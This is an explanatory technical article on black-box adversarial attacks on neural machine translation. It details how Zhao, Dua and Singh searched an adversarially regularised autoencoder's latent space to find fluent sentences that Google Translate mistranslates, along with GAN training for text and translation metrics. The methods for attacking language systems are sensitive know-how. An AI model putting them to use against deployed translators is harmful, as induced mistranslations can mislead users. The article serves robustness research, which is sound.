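# Black-box adversarial attacks on neural machine translation through continuous latent spaces

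## Black-box translators and the difficulty of perturbing text

In a black-box adversarial attack on a machine translation system, an attacker searches for sentences that the system translates wrongly. The attacker can send it text and read the translations but cannot look inside it. Researchers run these attacks to learn where translators fail. Translation errors can have serious consequences. In 2017, Facebook's translator turned an Arabic phrase that meant "good morning" into "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest, as Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou recount in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2018). The Arabic input differed by one character from the word that the system translated instead.

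Attackers usually edit the letters or words of a sentence directly. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) instead trained a generative model on ordinary English sentences so that it could produce new sentences resembling them. The model represents each sentence as a point in a latent space, a continuous vector space in which nearby points should represent similar sentences. They moved a sentence's point slightly, used the model to turn the new point back into words, and sent the resulting sentence to Google Translate.

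### How a neural translator works and what its user sees

A neural translator is a large network whose parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, come from training on sentences paired with their translations. It splits the source sentence into units (words, pieces of words or single characters) and gives each unit a vector. An encoder then combines these vectors, so that "bank" ends up with a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". A decoder produces the translation one unit at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, given the encoded source and the words produced so far. For a source sentence x and a translation of n words y₁ to yₙ, the probabilities multiply:

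P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at every step. Beam search keeps several partial translations (four, in some of the experiments by Ebrahimi and colleagues) and chooses the one with the best total score. In both methods, each word depends on the ones before it, so a change in the source that alters one choice between similarly probable words can also alter the rest of the translation.

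Large language models have since taken over much of the field. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 36 submissions to that year's contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) used such models. These models still generate text unit by unit, but some systems add a selection stage. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator that generates a pool of candidates for each passage, then has language models compare them in pairs and vote. Better models still have the weakness that attackers look for. Kocmi and colleagues found that the best systems of 2025 struggled with non-standard input and specialist terminology.

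The user of a commercial service sees very little of this. Google Cloud's *TranslateTextResponse*, the reference page for its translation service's output, lists the translated text, the name of the model if the user requested a particular one, the source language if the service had to detect it, and the glossary settings. It lists no probabilities or alternative translations. An attacker with this kind of access, called black-box access, can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see parameters, gradients or internal scores. Sending one sentence and receiving its translation counts as one query. Without scores, an attacker who changes a sentence and gets the same translation back cannot tell whether the system was close to producing a different one.

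### Adversarial examples and kinds of access

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err while resembling a valid input to a human. Errors are easy to recognise in a classifier, which sorts inputs into fixed categories, because the label changes. A translation has no label, so the attacker has to decide beforehand what counts as failure. Ebrahimi and colleagues distinguish three goals: making the translation worse in any way, removing a chosen word, and replacing a chosen word with another. Zhao and colleagues use a probing function, a yes-or-no test on a sentence and its translation.

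Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the system's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the model's error would change if each input value changed slightly. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked their own German-to-English model this way. In a sentence introducing a Dr Bob Childs as a violin maker and psychotherapist, they changed "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut", and "therapist" in the English output became "psychopath".

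An attacker with only black-box access can submit sentences to the translator and read the outputs. Using this method, Zhao and colleagues found that in October 2017 Google Translate rendered "People sitting in a living room eating" as a German sentence that combined "eating" and "living room" into a noun, so the people were sitting but not eating.

A transfer attack begins on a different model that the attacker controls. For example, someone might find the misspelling of "Psychotherapeut" on a translator running on their own computer and then paste the sentence into a commercial service. If "psychopath" appeared there too, the example would have transferred. Zhao and colleagues note that examples designed against one model often succeed against another for the same task. The attacker needs hardly any queries to the commercial system, but the attack works only where the two systems share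 the weakness.

How much an attacker gains from access to a model's gradients depends on the goal. Ebrahimi and colleagues changed a letter in every word of French test sentences and measured the English translations with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. Letters chosen with the gradient lowered the score to 4.27, and letters chosen at random lowered it to 6.98. When they swapped neighbouring letters in German words, random choices did slightly more damage than the gradient (4.74 against 4.94). Ruining a translation therefore did not require gradients, but removing or replacing a particular word in it was much harder without them. Their black-box attacker picked edits at random, however, so the comparison does not show what a more careful search using queries could achieve.

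### Why the image recipe fails for text

Much of the early work on adversarial examples concerned images, and its best-known recipe is the fast gradient sign method. An image is a grid of numbers x. If L(x, y) measures how badly a classifier does on that image when the right label is y, the attacker computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

which shifts every number by the same small amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction increases the error. In the example that Wiyatno and colleagues reproduce, the classifier GoogLeNet correctly labels a photograph as a panda, then labels the altered copy a gibbon with high confidence. A person sees the same panda in both.

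Gradient-based attacks need the model's gradient, which a black-box attacker cannot get. They also need inputs that can be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, but a translator's vocabulary is a list of separate words with nothing in between. An attacker who had the gradient could add it to a word's vector, but the result would almost never match the vector of any word, and the translator accepts only text. Rounding the result to the nearest word either restores the original word or replaces it with a different one.

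Gradients can be used to rank whole edits to a text. For each possible change of a letter a into a letter b, Ebrahimi and colleagues estimate the increase in error as the partial derivative for b minus the partial derivative for a, and take the largest. With an alphabet of size V and m words of up to n letters, there are V × m × n values to search. The estimate wrongly treats replacing a letter as a tiny step, and its rank correlation with the true increase in error was 0.61. That is good enough to guide a search, but each result must still be checked against the model.

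An attacker also cannot hide a change to text the way one can hide a change to pixels, because altering a letter produces either a visible misspelling or another word. German "nacht" (night) and "nackt" (naked) differ by one letter, and a translator that gives "nude" for the second is correct. For this reason, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only edits that produced no existing word, so their adversarial sentences contain obvious typing errors.

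Replacing entire words avoids the typing errors but can change a sentence's meaning or break its grammar. In "The doctor has not signed the form," replacing "not" with "now" reverses the meaning, and replacing "signed" with "sign" makes the sentence ungrammatical. A faithful translation of either version is no evidence of a fault in the translator, so an attack on text needs some guarantee of meaning preservation, which requires the changed sentence to mean the same as the original. Earlier methods relied on hand-written rules, heuristics or manual correction to keep their sentences valid, but Zhao and colleagues object that the results were still often ungrammatical.

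### Moving a point and decoding it

An alternative is to make the small change in a continuous space and let a trained model choose the wording. The attacker maps the original sentence to a vector, shifts the vector slightly, decodes it into a new sentence and sends that sentence to the translator. The attacker uses their own models to encode and decode, and needs only the translator's output, not its gradients.

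Moving through the latent space still changes the text in discrete steps, because many neighbouring points decode to the same sentence and one or more words switch only at a boundary. But the decoder has learned from whole sentences, so it can change several words together and keep the grammar intact where substituting one word at a time would break it. The attack therefore depends on the quality of the latent space, which researchers can build in several ways.

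An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns a sentence into a code c, a vector of fixed length, and the decoder reconstructs the sentence from c. An ordinary autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct its input sentences, so the points between codes, which the attacker wants to use, may not decode to anything sensible.

The variational autoencoder deals with this by encoding each sentence as a small cloud of points, described by a mean and a spread, instead of a single point. The decoder has to reconstruct the sentence from any point in the cloud, and a penalty keeps the clouds close to a standard Gaussian distribution. This leaves fewer gaps in the space, and decoding a random Gaussian vector can produce a new sentence.

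In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator maps a Gaussian noise vector z to an artificial example. A second network learns to tell artificial examples from real ones, and the generator learns to make that harder. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, not to attacks on a translator. A plain GAN has no encoder, so it can't supply the starting z for a given sentence. Zhao and colleagues add another network, the inverter, to supply it.

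In the version that they use, the second network is a Wasserstein critic, which assigns scores and gives no verdict of real or fake. Writing C for the critic and G for the generator, the critic's training maximises

E[C(x)] − E[C(G(z))]

the average score of real examples minus the average score of generated ones, and the generator's training minimises the same quantity. Provided that the critic's score cannot change too steeply from one point to the next, the largest possible gap equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions. One can picture this as the smallest average distance over which generated examples would have to move in order to be distributed like the real ones. The distance shrinks gradually as the generator improves, which makes training more stable than in the original GAN. For text, Zhao and colleagues combine the critic with an autoencoder, in a design with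 the name adversarially regularised autoencoder (ARAE), so that the generator produces codes and the decoder takes care of the words.

### How translations are scored

An attacker who wants to show that a translation got worse needs a measure of quality. The oldest automatic measures count overlap with a reference, a translation prepared in advance. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, give the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" with the faulty translation "I don't speak Spanish!" and the correction "We don't speak Italian." Leaving punctuation aside, two of the four words in the faulty version also occur in the correct one, as does one of its three word pairs, but no run of three words does. BLEU multiplies such proportions, normally for runs of one to four words, and lowers the score of translations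 that are too short. A single sentence with no matching run of four words therefore scores zero unless the software smooths the counts, so BLEU suits whole test sets better than single sentences. chrF compares runs of characters and gives partial credit for a word with the wrong ending.

Some metrics learn to predict human ratings. COMET-22 converts the source, translation and reference into vectors and predicts a rating from them, and was trained on ratings from earlier WMT contests. CometKiwi does the same without the reference. Scoring a translation from the source alone is called quality estimation. More recently, researchers have asked large language models for a score. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues find that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are competitive with large proprietary ones at this task, so a tester can run the scoring model privately.

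Opinions on which score to trust have changed from year to year. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues found that language models were best at ranking whole systems, while chrF and two other reference-based measures did best on single segments (sentences or short passages). The 2026 results look different. *Hy-MT3*, by Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026), reprints official WMT figures for agreement with human ratings. A selection follows, with higher numbers meaning closer agreement.

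| Score | Uses a reference | Single segments | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | no | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | no | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on pieces of words) | yes | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| CometKiwi-22 | no | 0.426 | 0.724 |

According to WMT (2026), the two years used different measures of segment-level agreement, and the 2026 references were corrected or automatically selected machine output, so the change in ranking may be partly due to the set-up. The single-segment column is the relevant one for attacks, because an attack succeeds or fails on one sentence. CometKiwi does poorly in that column, so a drop in its score is weak evidence that a particular translation has failed.

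Nearly all measures miss certain errors. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) swapped names in references, for instance a painter called Vicente Siso for Pablo Picasso, and checked whether each measure then scored the same translation lower, as it should. chrF scored it higher in 98% of cases. MetricX-24, the most reliable of the five reference-based measures tested, still did so in 23%. Unaltered human references also contain errors. In the WMT data from 2022 to 2024, between 19% and 87% of reference segments had at least one, depending on the language pair.

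A sentence altered by an attack has no reference translation, and the original sentence's reference remains valid only if the meaning has not changed. For attacks that aim to remove one word from the translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues instead compare the translator's outputs before and after the attack, T and T′. They also define an ideal result, T*, which is T with only the chosen word blanked out. The attack succeeds if BLEU(T, T′) divided by BLEU(T, T*) reaches a threshold α. A high α excludes attacks that remove the word by turning the whole translation into gibberish.

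## How a sentence is mapped to a continuous space

*Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (Junbo Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes the ARAE, a model first circulated in 2017 that Zhengli Zhao, Dua and Singh adapted for their attack on Google Translate. The ARAE's generator produces codes because GANs are very hard to train to produce words directly.

### Why words block the training of a GAN

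A GAN's generator learns from gradients. The second network scores an artificial example, and the gradient of that score shows how to change each number in the example to make it more realistic. Training passes this gradient back through the example to the generator's parameters. Applying this method to words raises the same problem as applying the image attacks to them. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that the vocabulary probably has no word that corresponds to a "slight change".

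The gradient disappears at the moment when the generator picks a word. Suppose that it gives "dog" a score of 2.0 and "cat" a score of 1.5, and outputs the word with the higher score. Raising the score of "cat" to 1.6 changes nothing in the output, so the derivative is zero. Once the score passes 2.0 the output jumps to "cat", and at the jump there is no derivative at all. Picking words at random in proportion to their probabilities doesn't help. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato (2016), in *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution*, write random sampling as adding a random number gᵢ, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to each word's score hᵢ and taking the largest total:

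y = one_hot(argmaxᵢ (hᵢ + gᵢ))

Here one_hot produces a vector with a 1 for the chosen word and a 0 for every other word. The gradient of y with respect to the scores is still zero.

One of the usual remedies, the Gumbel-softmax distribution, replaces the hard choice with a soft one:

y = softmax((h + g) / τ)

Each word receives a share between 0 and 1, and the shares change smoothly with the words' scores, so a gradient can pass through. The temperature τ controls how evenly the shares are spread. When τ is near zero, one word gets almost the whole share, and when τ is very high, all words get nearly equal shares. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato lowered τ from 5 to 1 during training. They tested the method on 5,000 arithmetic strings of at most 12 characters, such as "x + x - x/x". Some of the generated strings closely resembled the training data, while others had several operators in a row.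 They presented this as a proof of concept. According to Zhao, Kim and colleagues, scaling the approach to natural language was still an open problem in 2018.

The other remedy, the policy gradient, comes from reinforcement learning and treats each word as a move in a game with a reward at the end. In SeqGAN, the generator G samples a complete sentence, and the reward is the probability that the second network assigns to the sentence being real. The generator's parameters then move in the direction

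Σₜ Q(y₁, …, yₜ) · ∇ log G(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where Q is the expected reward after choosing the word yₜ. A word that tends to lead to realistic sentences becomes more probable. The only derivative in the formula is that of the generator's own log-probability, which is smooth, so no gradient has to cross the choice of a word. But the second network can judge only finished sentences. To estimate Q for an unfinished one, Yu and colleagues completed it at random several times and averaged the rewards. They also had to train the generator on ordinary next-word prediction before the contest could begin.

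Neither remedy adds the encoder that a plain GAN lacks, so an attacker would still have no vector for a given sentence.

### Training on codes instead of words

The ARAE avoids the problem by holding the contest between codes, which are ordinary vectors that can change by small amounts. Its text version has four networks:

- The encoder is an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a vector of 300 numbers as it goes. The final vector, rescaled to length 1, is the code c.
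- The decoder is another LSTM. It receives c at every step and computes a probability for each word in the vocabulary.
- The generator G, a small network with one hidden layer, maps a Gaussian noise vector z of 100 numbers to an artificial code G(z) of 300 numbers, each between −1 and 1.
- The critic C maps a code to a single score, and has no role after training.

The model generates a new sentence by drawing z, computing G(z) and decoding the result. It reconstructs an existing sentence by encoding it and decoding the resulting code. Both processes use the same decoder, so the codes G produces have to resemble those of real sentences.

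The training objective expresses this requirement as

minimise L_rec + λ · W(P_enc, P_gen)

where L_rec = E[−log p(x | enc(x))] is the reconstruction loss. It is the average negative log-probability that the decoder gives to the original sentence x after receiving its code. If the decoder gave every original sentence a probability of 1, the loss would be zero, and at a probability of 0.1 it would be about 2.3. W is the Wasserstein distance between P_enc, the distribution of the codes of real sentences, and P_gen, the distribution of codes that the model uses for generation. Researchers call P_gen the prior. The number λ sets how much the distance counts.

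The model needs both terms. Using only the reconstruction loss would give an ordinary autoencoder, with unreliable gaps between codes. If the distance were the only term, the encoder and the generator could reduce it to zero by sending everything to a single point.

Training repeats three updates, each on a fresh batch of sentences:

1. The encoder and decoder change to reduce the reconstruction loss.
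2. The critic changes to increase E[C(enc(x))] − E[C(G(z))], the average score of real codes minus that of generated codes. Afterwards the program clips every critic parameter to the range from −0.01 to 0.01, which limits how steeply the score can vary. For text, this update runs five times per round.
3. The encoder and generator change to reduce the same difference, while the critic stays fixed.

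The third update also changes the real codes, whereas in an ordinary GAN the real examples are fixed and only the generator adapts. The codes change because the encoder learns to place sentences where the critic gives lower scores, which is the "adversarial regularisation" in the model's name. The gradients in the second and third updates pass only through codes, never through a choice of words.

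Zhao, Kim and colleagues call the clipping a naive approximation, and mention that other researchers got slightly better results with a penalty on the critic's gradient. They also added Gaussian noise to the codes and gradually reduced it to zero during training, so the decoder initially received points slightly away from each code. To track progress, they compared the total variance of real and generated codes, which matched after several passes through the data. This is only a rough check, because two distributions can have the same total variance and still differ in shape.

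A larger λ pulls the codes harder towards the prior, which can make the output less faithful to the input sentence. In a separate experiment, Zhao, Kim and colleagues trained an extended ARAE to rewrite Yelp reviews with the opposite sentiment. When they raised λ from 1 to 10, the share of rewrites that an automatic classifier accepted rose from 73.4% to 81.8%, but the BLEU overlap with the original review fell from 31.15 to 20.18. This loss of overlap could be a problem for an attacker who wants to stay close to a given sentence.

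Zhao, Dua and Singh kept the general design for the attack but changed the encoder and added an inverter, which maps a sentence's code back to a noise vector.

### The choice of prior

An earlier, simpler model, the adversarial autoencoder, uses a fixed prior, such as a standard Gaussian, instead of a generator. Its critic compares the codes of real sentences with random vectors from that prior. When Zhao, Kim and colleagues trained it on text, it produced the same sentences repeatedly for different random vectors, a failure called mode collapse. They also measured reverse perplexity, which is higher when the generated sentences cover real text badly. The adversarial autoencoder scored 980, and the ARAE, which learns its prior, scored 82.2.

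They also tried a variational autoencoder with a Gaussian prior. Its decoder ignored the latent code and predicted each word only from the preceding words. Such a model may write acceptable sentences, but moving a point in its latent space does not change them systematically, so the model is of no use to an attacker.

A learned prior makes the matching easier because the generator can transform the Gaussian noise into a more complicated distribution, and the encoder can move the codes towards it. But a very flexible generator could imitate any arrangement of codes, so training would no longer push the encoder to produce an orderly one. Zhao, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their codes are much less constrained than under a fixed prior, but they found that a small generator still regularised the encoder considerably.

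Other fixed priors can work, however. Cífka, Alfonseca and colleagues (2018), in *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none*, trained several kinds of autoencoder on 200,000 one-sentence summaries of news articles. An adversarial autoencoder with a uniform prior on the surface of a sphere did not collapse the way the Gaussian one had. They then removed the adversarial training, keeping only the sphere and the noise added to the codes. Human raters rated this plain model's sentences 3.07 out of 5 for fluency, against 2.83 for the adversarial version. The ARAE also places its codes on a sphere and adds noise to them. The drop from 980 to 82.2 is therefore good evidence against a Gaussian prior for this kind of model, but weaker evidence that a learned generator is the best replacement.

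### What the theory guarantees

The training objective compares codes, while the aim is to produce realistic sentences. To connect the two, Zhao, Kim and colleagues derive a bound on the total variation distance between the model's sentences and real ones:

TV = ½ Σₓ |p_model(x) − p_real(x)|

The sum runs over all possible sentences x up to a maximum length. The distance is 0 if the model produces every sentence exactly as often as it occurs in real text, and 1 if the two have no sentence in common. The bound holds on condition that the codes of real sentences follow exactly the same distribution as the prior. In that case

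TV ≤ (2 / log 2) · E[−log p(x | c)]

where c is the code of the real sentence x, so the expectation on the right is the reconstruction loss.

The argument is short. Draw a real sentence, encode it, and let the decoder return the sentence that it considers most probable. Because the codes follow the prior, sentences obtained in this way have the same distribution as sentences that the model generates from scratch. The generated distribution can therefore differ from the real one only to the extent that decoding fails to return the original. Whenever it fails, some other sentence was at least as probable, so the original had a probability of at most one half and a loss of at least log 2. The failure rate thus cannot exceed the average loss divided by log 2. (The factor of 2 in the published bound makes it looser than this argument requires, but it remains true.)

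The trained model only approximates the setting of the theorem. The theorem requires the codes to match the prior exactly, but training only penalises a mismatch, and the penalty depends on the clipped critic's estimate of the Wasserstein distance. The theorem also allows an encoder that assigns codes at random, while the ARAE's encoder gives each sentence a single code. Finding the most probable sentence would take too much computation, so the model uses greedy decoding. Zhao, Kim and colleagues leave the size of these gaps to future work.

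Even if the codes had matched the prior perfectly, the bound would not have been informative. In one of their tests, the ARAE's average reconstruction loss on intact sentences was 2.19. Dividing by log 2 gives about 3.2, or 6.3 with the published factor, but a total variation distance is at most 1. The theory gives a reason for training the model this way, but the quality of its sentences can only be determined by testing.

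### The training sentences

The ARAE's text experiments and the attack both used the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). They built it for a different task, natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The corpus has 570,152 sentence pairs. The first sentence in nearly every pair is a caption from Flickr30k, a collection of photographs that crowd workers had described in plain terms.

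About 2,500 other workers wrote the second sentences. Each worker saw a caption without its photograph and had to write one description that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

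The resulting text is simple and repetitive. Captions average 14.1 tokens (words and punctuation marks), the workers' sentences average 8.3, and the corpus contains 37,026 distinct words. An automatic parser classed 74.0% of the captions and 88.9% of the workers' sentences as complete sentences. Many of the rest are noun phrases such as "An older and younger man smiling". *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that the workers' true descriptions tended to avoid mentioning gender, their possibly true ones often stated a purpose, and their false ones often contained a negation.

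The ARAE learns from single sentences and does not need the labels, but Zhao, Kim and colleagues used some of them to test whether the codes carry information about content. With 22.2% of the labels, a classifier that also learned from unlabelled sentences through an ARAE reached 70.9% accuracy on the inference task. Accuracy was 68.5% with a plain autoencoder in place of the ARAE, and 65.9% when the classifier was trained on the labelled pairs alone.

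The choice of corpus limits what an attacker's search can find. A decoder trained only on descriptions of people and animals in everyday scenes will generate similar descriptions, such as the sentence about people eating in a living room that Google Translate failed on. It has no examples of the language used in contracts or medical instructions. Zhao, Dua and Singh narrowed the range further by training only on sentences of up to ten words, which probably excluded most of the captions.

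### The quality of generated sentences

Zhao, Kim and colleagues measured the quality of the ARAE's output with perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each word of a text, given the words before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty was equivalent, on average, to a choice among 20 equally likely words.

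They generated 100,000 sentences from each of three models of the same size: the ARAE, a plain autoencoder and an ordinary recurrent language model. The plain autoencoder has no prior to draw from, so they fitted a Gaussian distribution to its codes after training and sampled from that.

For reverse perplexity, they trained a new language model on the generated sentences and tested it on real sentences that had not been used to train any of the models. A low value means that the generated sentences are varied and realistic enough to train a model that predicts real text well. For forward perplexity, they trained a language model on real sentences and tested it on the generated ones. A low value means that the model assigns the generated sentences high probability, which suggests they are fluent.

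| Source of sentences | Reverse perplexity | Forward perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 27.4 | – |
| ARAE | 82.2 | 44.3 |
| Language model | 90.6 | 18.8 |
| Plain autoencoder | 97.3 | 87.8 |

The adversarial training helped, since the ARAE beat the plain autoencoder on both measures. The ARAE also beat the language model in reverse perplexity, which surprised Zhao, Kim and colleagues, but this lead was small compared with the gap between the ARAE and real data. A model trained on ARAE sentences still had three times as high a perplexity on real text as a model trained on real text.

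The language model had a far better forward perplexity than the ARAE, but part of this advantage may come from generating less varied sentences. Its forward perplexity was 18.8, lower than the 27.4 that a model trained on real text gives to real sentences, and *From Unsupervised Machine Translation To Adversarial Text Generation* (2020) treats a forward perplexity below that of real data as a sign that the generated sentences lack diversity. Still, the ARAE's published samples do show a problem with fluency. They include plausible captions such as "The dogs are sleeping in bed", but also garbled sentences such as "The man is small sitting in two men that tell a children".

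Gagnon-Marchand, Sadeghi and colleagues (2018), in *SALSA-TEXT*, give an extreme example of how forward perplexity can mislead. They trained the original ARAE on news sentences averaging about 23 words. Its forward perplexity was 37, the best of the four models compared, and human raters also gave it the highest score for fluency, but its reverse perplexity was 8,857. All six printed samples begin with "A man" and deal with arrests, accusations or sentencing for violent crimes. The raters judged each sentence separately, so they could not notice the repetition. When the recurrent networks were replaced with Transformers, a newer type of network, reverse perplexity fell to 1,008 and forward perplexity rose to 106. These values are not comparable with those for SNLI because the text and vocabulary differ.

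The ARAE also did poorly on shorter news text. In the comparison by Cífka and colleagues, raters scored the fluency of 200 sentences from each model on a scale from 1 (gibberish) to 5 (natural). Sentences that the ARAE generated from random noise averaged 2.08 with its default settings and 1.68 with settings matched to the other models. Sentences from an ordinary language model averaged 2.69, and real sentences averaged 4.42. One of the ARAE's samples was "The A woman 24, is gun with."

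The same ARAE with matched settings was among the best at reconstruction. Its reconstructions of news summaries had a BLEU score of 72.21 against the originals. The variational autoencoder produced the most fluent random samples (3.46) but had a reconstruction score of only 10.27. A latent-space attack needs both accurate reconstruction and fluent samples, because it starts from a given sentence and then moves to points that no sentence was encoded to. Cífka and colleagues suggest that the ARAE's poor samples may be due to the harder text or to its sensitivity to training settings. Zhao, Kim and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and that they had tested the model only on simple data, such as short sentences.

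### Moving sentences with vector offsets

For the attack, it also matters whether moving through the latent space changes the sentence in an orderly way. Zhao, Kim and colleagues tested this with vector offsets. They generated a million sentences and used a parser to identify the main verb, subject and modifier of each. To change the main verb of a sentence from "sleeping" to "walking", they took its latent vector, subtracted the average vector of all sentences with the main verb "sleeping" and added the average vector of those with "walking". In the notation used here, they decoded G(z + t), where t is the offset, so they moved the noise vector z, as the attack does.

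They sampled 100 sentences from each shifted vector and counted a match if at least one had the desired property. The match rate was 85% for "walking" and ranged from 70% for "several" to 92% for "man" among the other five targets. They also measured the share of words in a matching sentence that came from the original. This was 79.5% for "walking", so about two words in a ten-word sentence were new, one of them presumably the verb.

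One of the better results turned "A women are walking outside near a man" into "Three women are standing near a man walking", which changes the verb as intended and also corrects the grammar. An offset meant to introduce the word "two" turned "Some child head a playing plastic with drink" into "Two children playing a head with plastic drink". This counts as a success, although neither sentence makes sense. Some of the starting sentences were already garbled because the ARAE had generated them.

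Allowing 100 attempts also inflates the match rates. If each sampled sentence had only a 2% chance of showing the desired property, independently of the others, about 87% of the shifted vectors would still produce a match. The test shows that directions in the latent space are somewhat connected to particular words, but the chance that a single decoded sentence follows the intended direction may be much lower than the match rates.

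Zhao, Kim and colleagues also decoded points along a straight line between two random latent vectors. In one example, the subject of the sentence changes from a man to a lady and then to a crowd, after which three consecutive points all decode to "A lot of people is outdoors in an urban setting".

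## Searching the latent space with queries alone

Zhao, Dua and Singh trained the inverter to find the noise vector for a given sentence, and wrote two algorithms for searching around the vector it produces.

### One sentence through the system

One sentence in their Google Translate experiment was "People sitting in a dim restaurant eating". The attack worked on it as follows:

1. The encoder turned the sentence into a code c of 300 numbers.
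2. The inverter turned c into a noise vector z₀ of 100 numbers.
3. The search program added a short random vector ε, which gave z̃ = z₀ + ε.
4. The generator turned z̃ into a new code, again of 300 numbers.
5. The decoder turned the new code into "People sitting in a living room eating."
6. Google Translate returned a German translation of the new sentence.
7. The probing function checked the English against the German, in which the verb for "eating" was missing.

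The program repeats steps 3 to 7 with a different ε for every sample, and only step 6 costs a query.

The code Zhao, Dua and Singh released for their text experiments builds on that of the original ARAE. They kept its single-layer LSTM decoder but replaced the LSTM encoder with a convolutional network, which applies the same weights to each group of neighbouring words. Its three layers combine groups of five, five and three positions and move two positions at a time, so each layer shortens the sequence and each remaining position covers more of the sentence. They found that this encoder gave more coherent sentences than the LSTM, but published no measurements of this. The perplexities and human ratings of the original ARAE are therefore only a rough guide to the model used in the attack.

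The training sentences were limited to ten words, so an attacker would have to shorten a 25-word sentence from a contract before searching. OpenAttack, a Python library of attacks on text classifiers, contains a reimplementation that crudely cuts the input after ten positions, the first of which holds a start marker, and searches around the remaining fragment.

The attacker could also add random noise to c directly, without the inverter or the generator, but real codes probably occupy a small part of the 300-dimensional space, and a random step could easily leave it. Codes from the generator resemble real ones, so changing the noise vector should produce a new code that the decoder can still handle. The search also covers 100 dimensions instead of 300. However, the attacker has to rely on the inverter for the starting point.

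### Training the inverter

The inverter I is a small feed-forward network like the generator. Zhao, Dua and Singh trained it after the other networks, adjusting only its own parameters to minimise

E‖G(I(c)) − c‖ + E[JSD(z, I(G(z)))]

In the first term, c is the code of a real sentence. The inverter maps c to a noise vector, the generator maps that vector back to a code, and the term measures how far the new code is from c. If codes had only two numbers and c = (0.6, 0.8) came back as (0.6, 0.5), the error would be 0.3.

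The second term starts from a random noise vector z. The generator turns z into a code, the inverter turns the code back into a noise vector, and the term compares the two vectors. It is meant to make the inverter's output resemble the Gaussian noise the generator was trained on. Without it, the inverter might return a vector far outside that range that still produced the right code, and the neighbours of such a vector could decode to anything.

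JSD stands for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions P and Q. With M as the average of the two distributions,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(P/M) over outcomes drawn from P (and likewise for Q). The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and log 2 if they do not overlap. The published formula applies this measure to a pair of single vectors without stating how each one becomes a distribution. If the training compares the distribution of all inverted vectors with that of the Gaussian noise, an inverter could do well on the second term while sending individual codes to the wrong vectors, and only the first term would count against it.

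The inverter for images has a stricter second term, λ‖I(G(z)) − z‖, which is zero only if the inverter recovers the original vector z. Its first term compares the pixels of the original image with those of the reconstruction. The text version compares codes instead, because sentences cannot be subtracted from one another as pixels can.

Even a well-trained inverter will usually find only a noise vector whose code is close to c. The generator takes 100 numbers as input, so the codes it can produce form a surface of at most 100 dimensions inside a 300-dimensional space, and the code of a real sentence may not lie exactly on this surface. The decoder adds errors too, so z₀ may not decode to the original sentence. For instance, "People sitting in a dim restaurant eating" might come back without "dim".

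Neither search algorithm checks for this. Both compare the output for each new sentence with the output for the original sentence, not its reconstruction. If the reconstruction's output already differs enough to pass the test, the search may succeed almost immediately and report a tiny latent distance, although the sentence has visibly changed. An attacker can check the reconstruction by decoding z₀ before the search, which takes no queries.

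Zhao, Dua and Singh acknowledge that the search depends on the inverter's accuracy. They found that fine-tuning z₀ for each input, with the trained generator fixed, could improve the adversarial examples. This requires no queries either, because the attacker has the gradients of their own networks.

### The definition of a natural adversarial example

Formally, the attack looks for the noise vector closest to z₀ whose sentence changes the output of the attacked system. For a classifier f and an original sentence x, the natural adversarial example x* is

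x* = dec(G(z*)), where z* = argmin ‖z̃ − z₀‖ subject to f(dec(G(z̃))) ≠ f(x)

Here dec is the decoder, z₀ = I(enc(x)), and z* is the vector z̃ with the smallest distance among those that meet the condition. That distance is the latent distance Δz. For a translator, the condition is instead that the probing function returns true for the decoded sentence and its translation.

The formula has no separate condition for grammar or meaning. The generator and decoder are supposed to keep the sentence grammatical, and the short distance is supposed to keep it similar to the original.

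Zhao, Dua and Singh use artificial data to show why distance should be measured in the latent space. Their data points lie along a curve in a plane, which a classifier divides with a horizontal line. From a point below the line, the shortest way across is straight up, but it ends where no data occur. In the latent space, distance follows the curve, so the nearest adversarial example is where the curve crosses the line. For text, the equivalent of that example would be a slightly different photograph caption rather than a string of letters that nobody would write.

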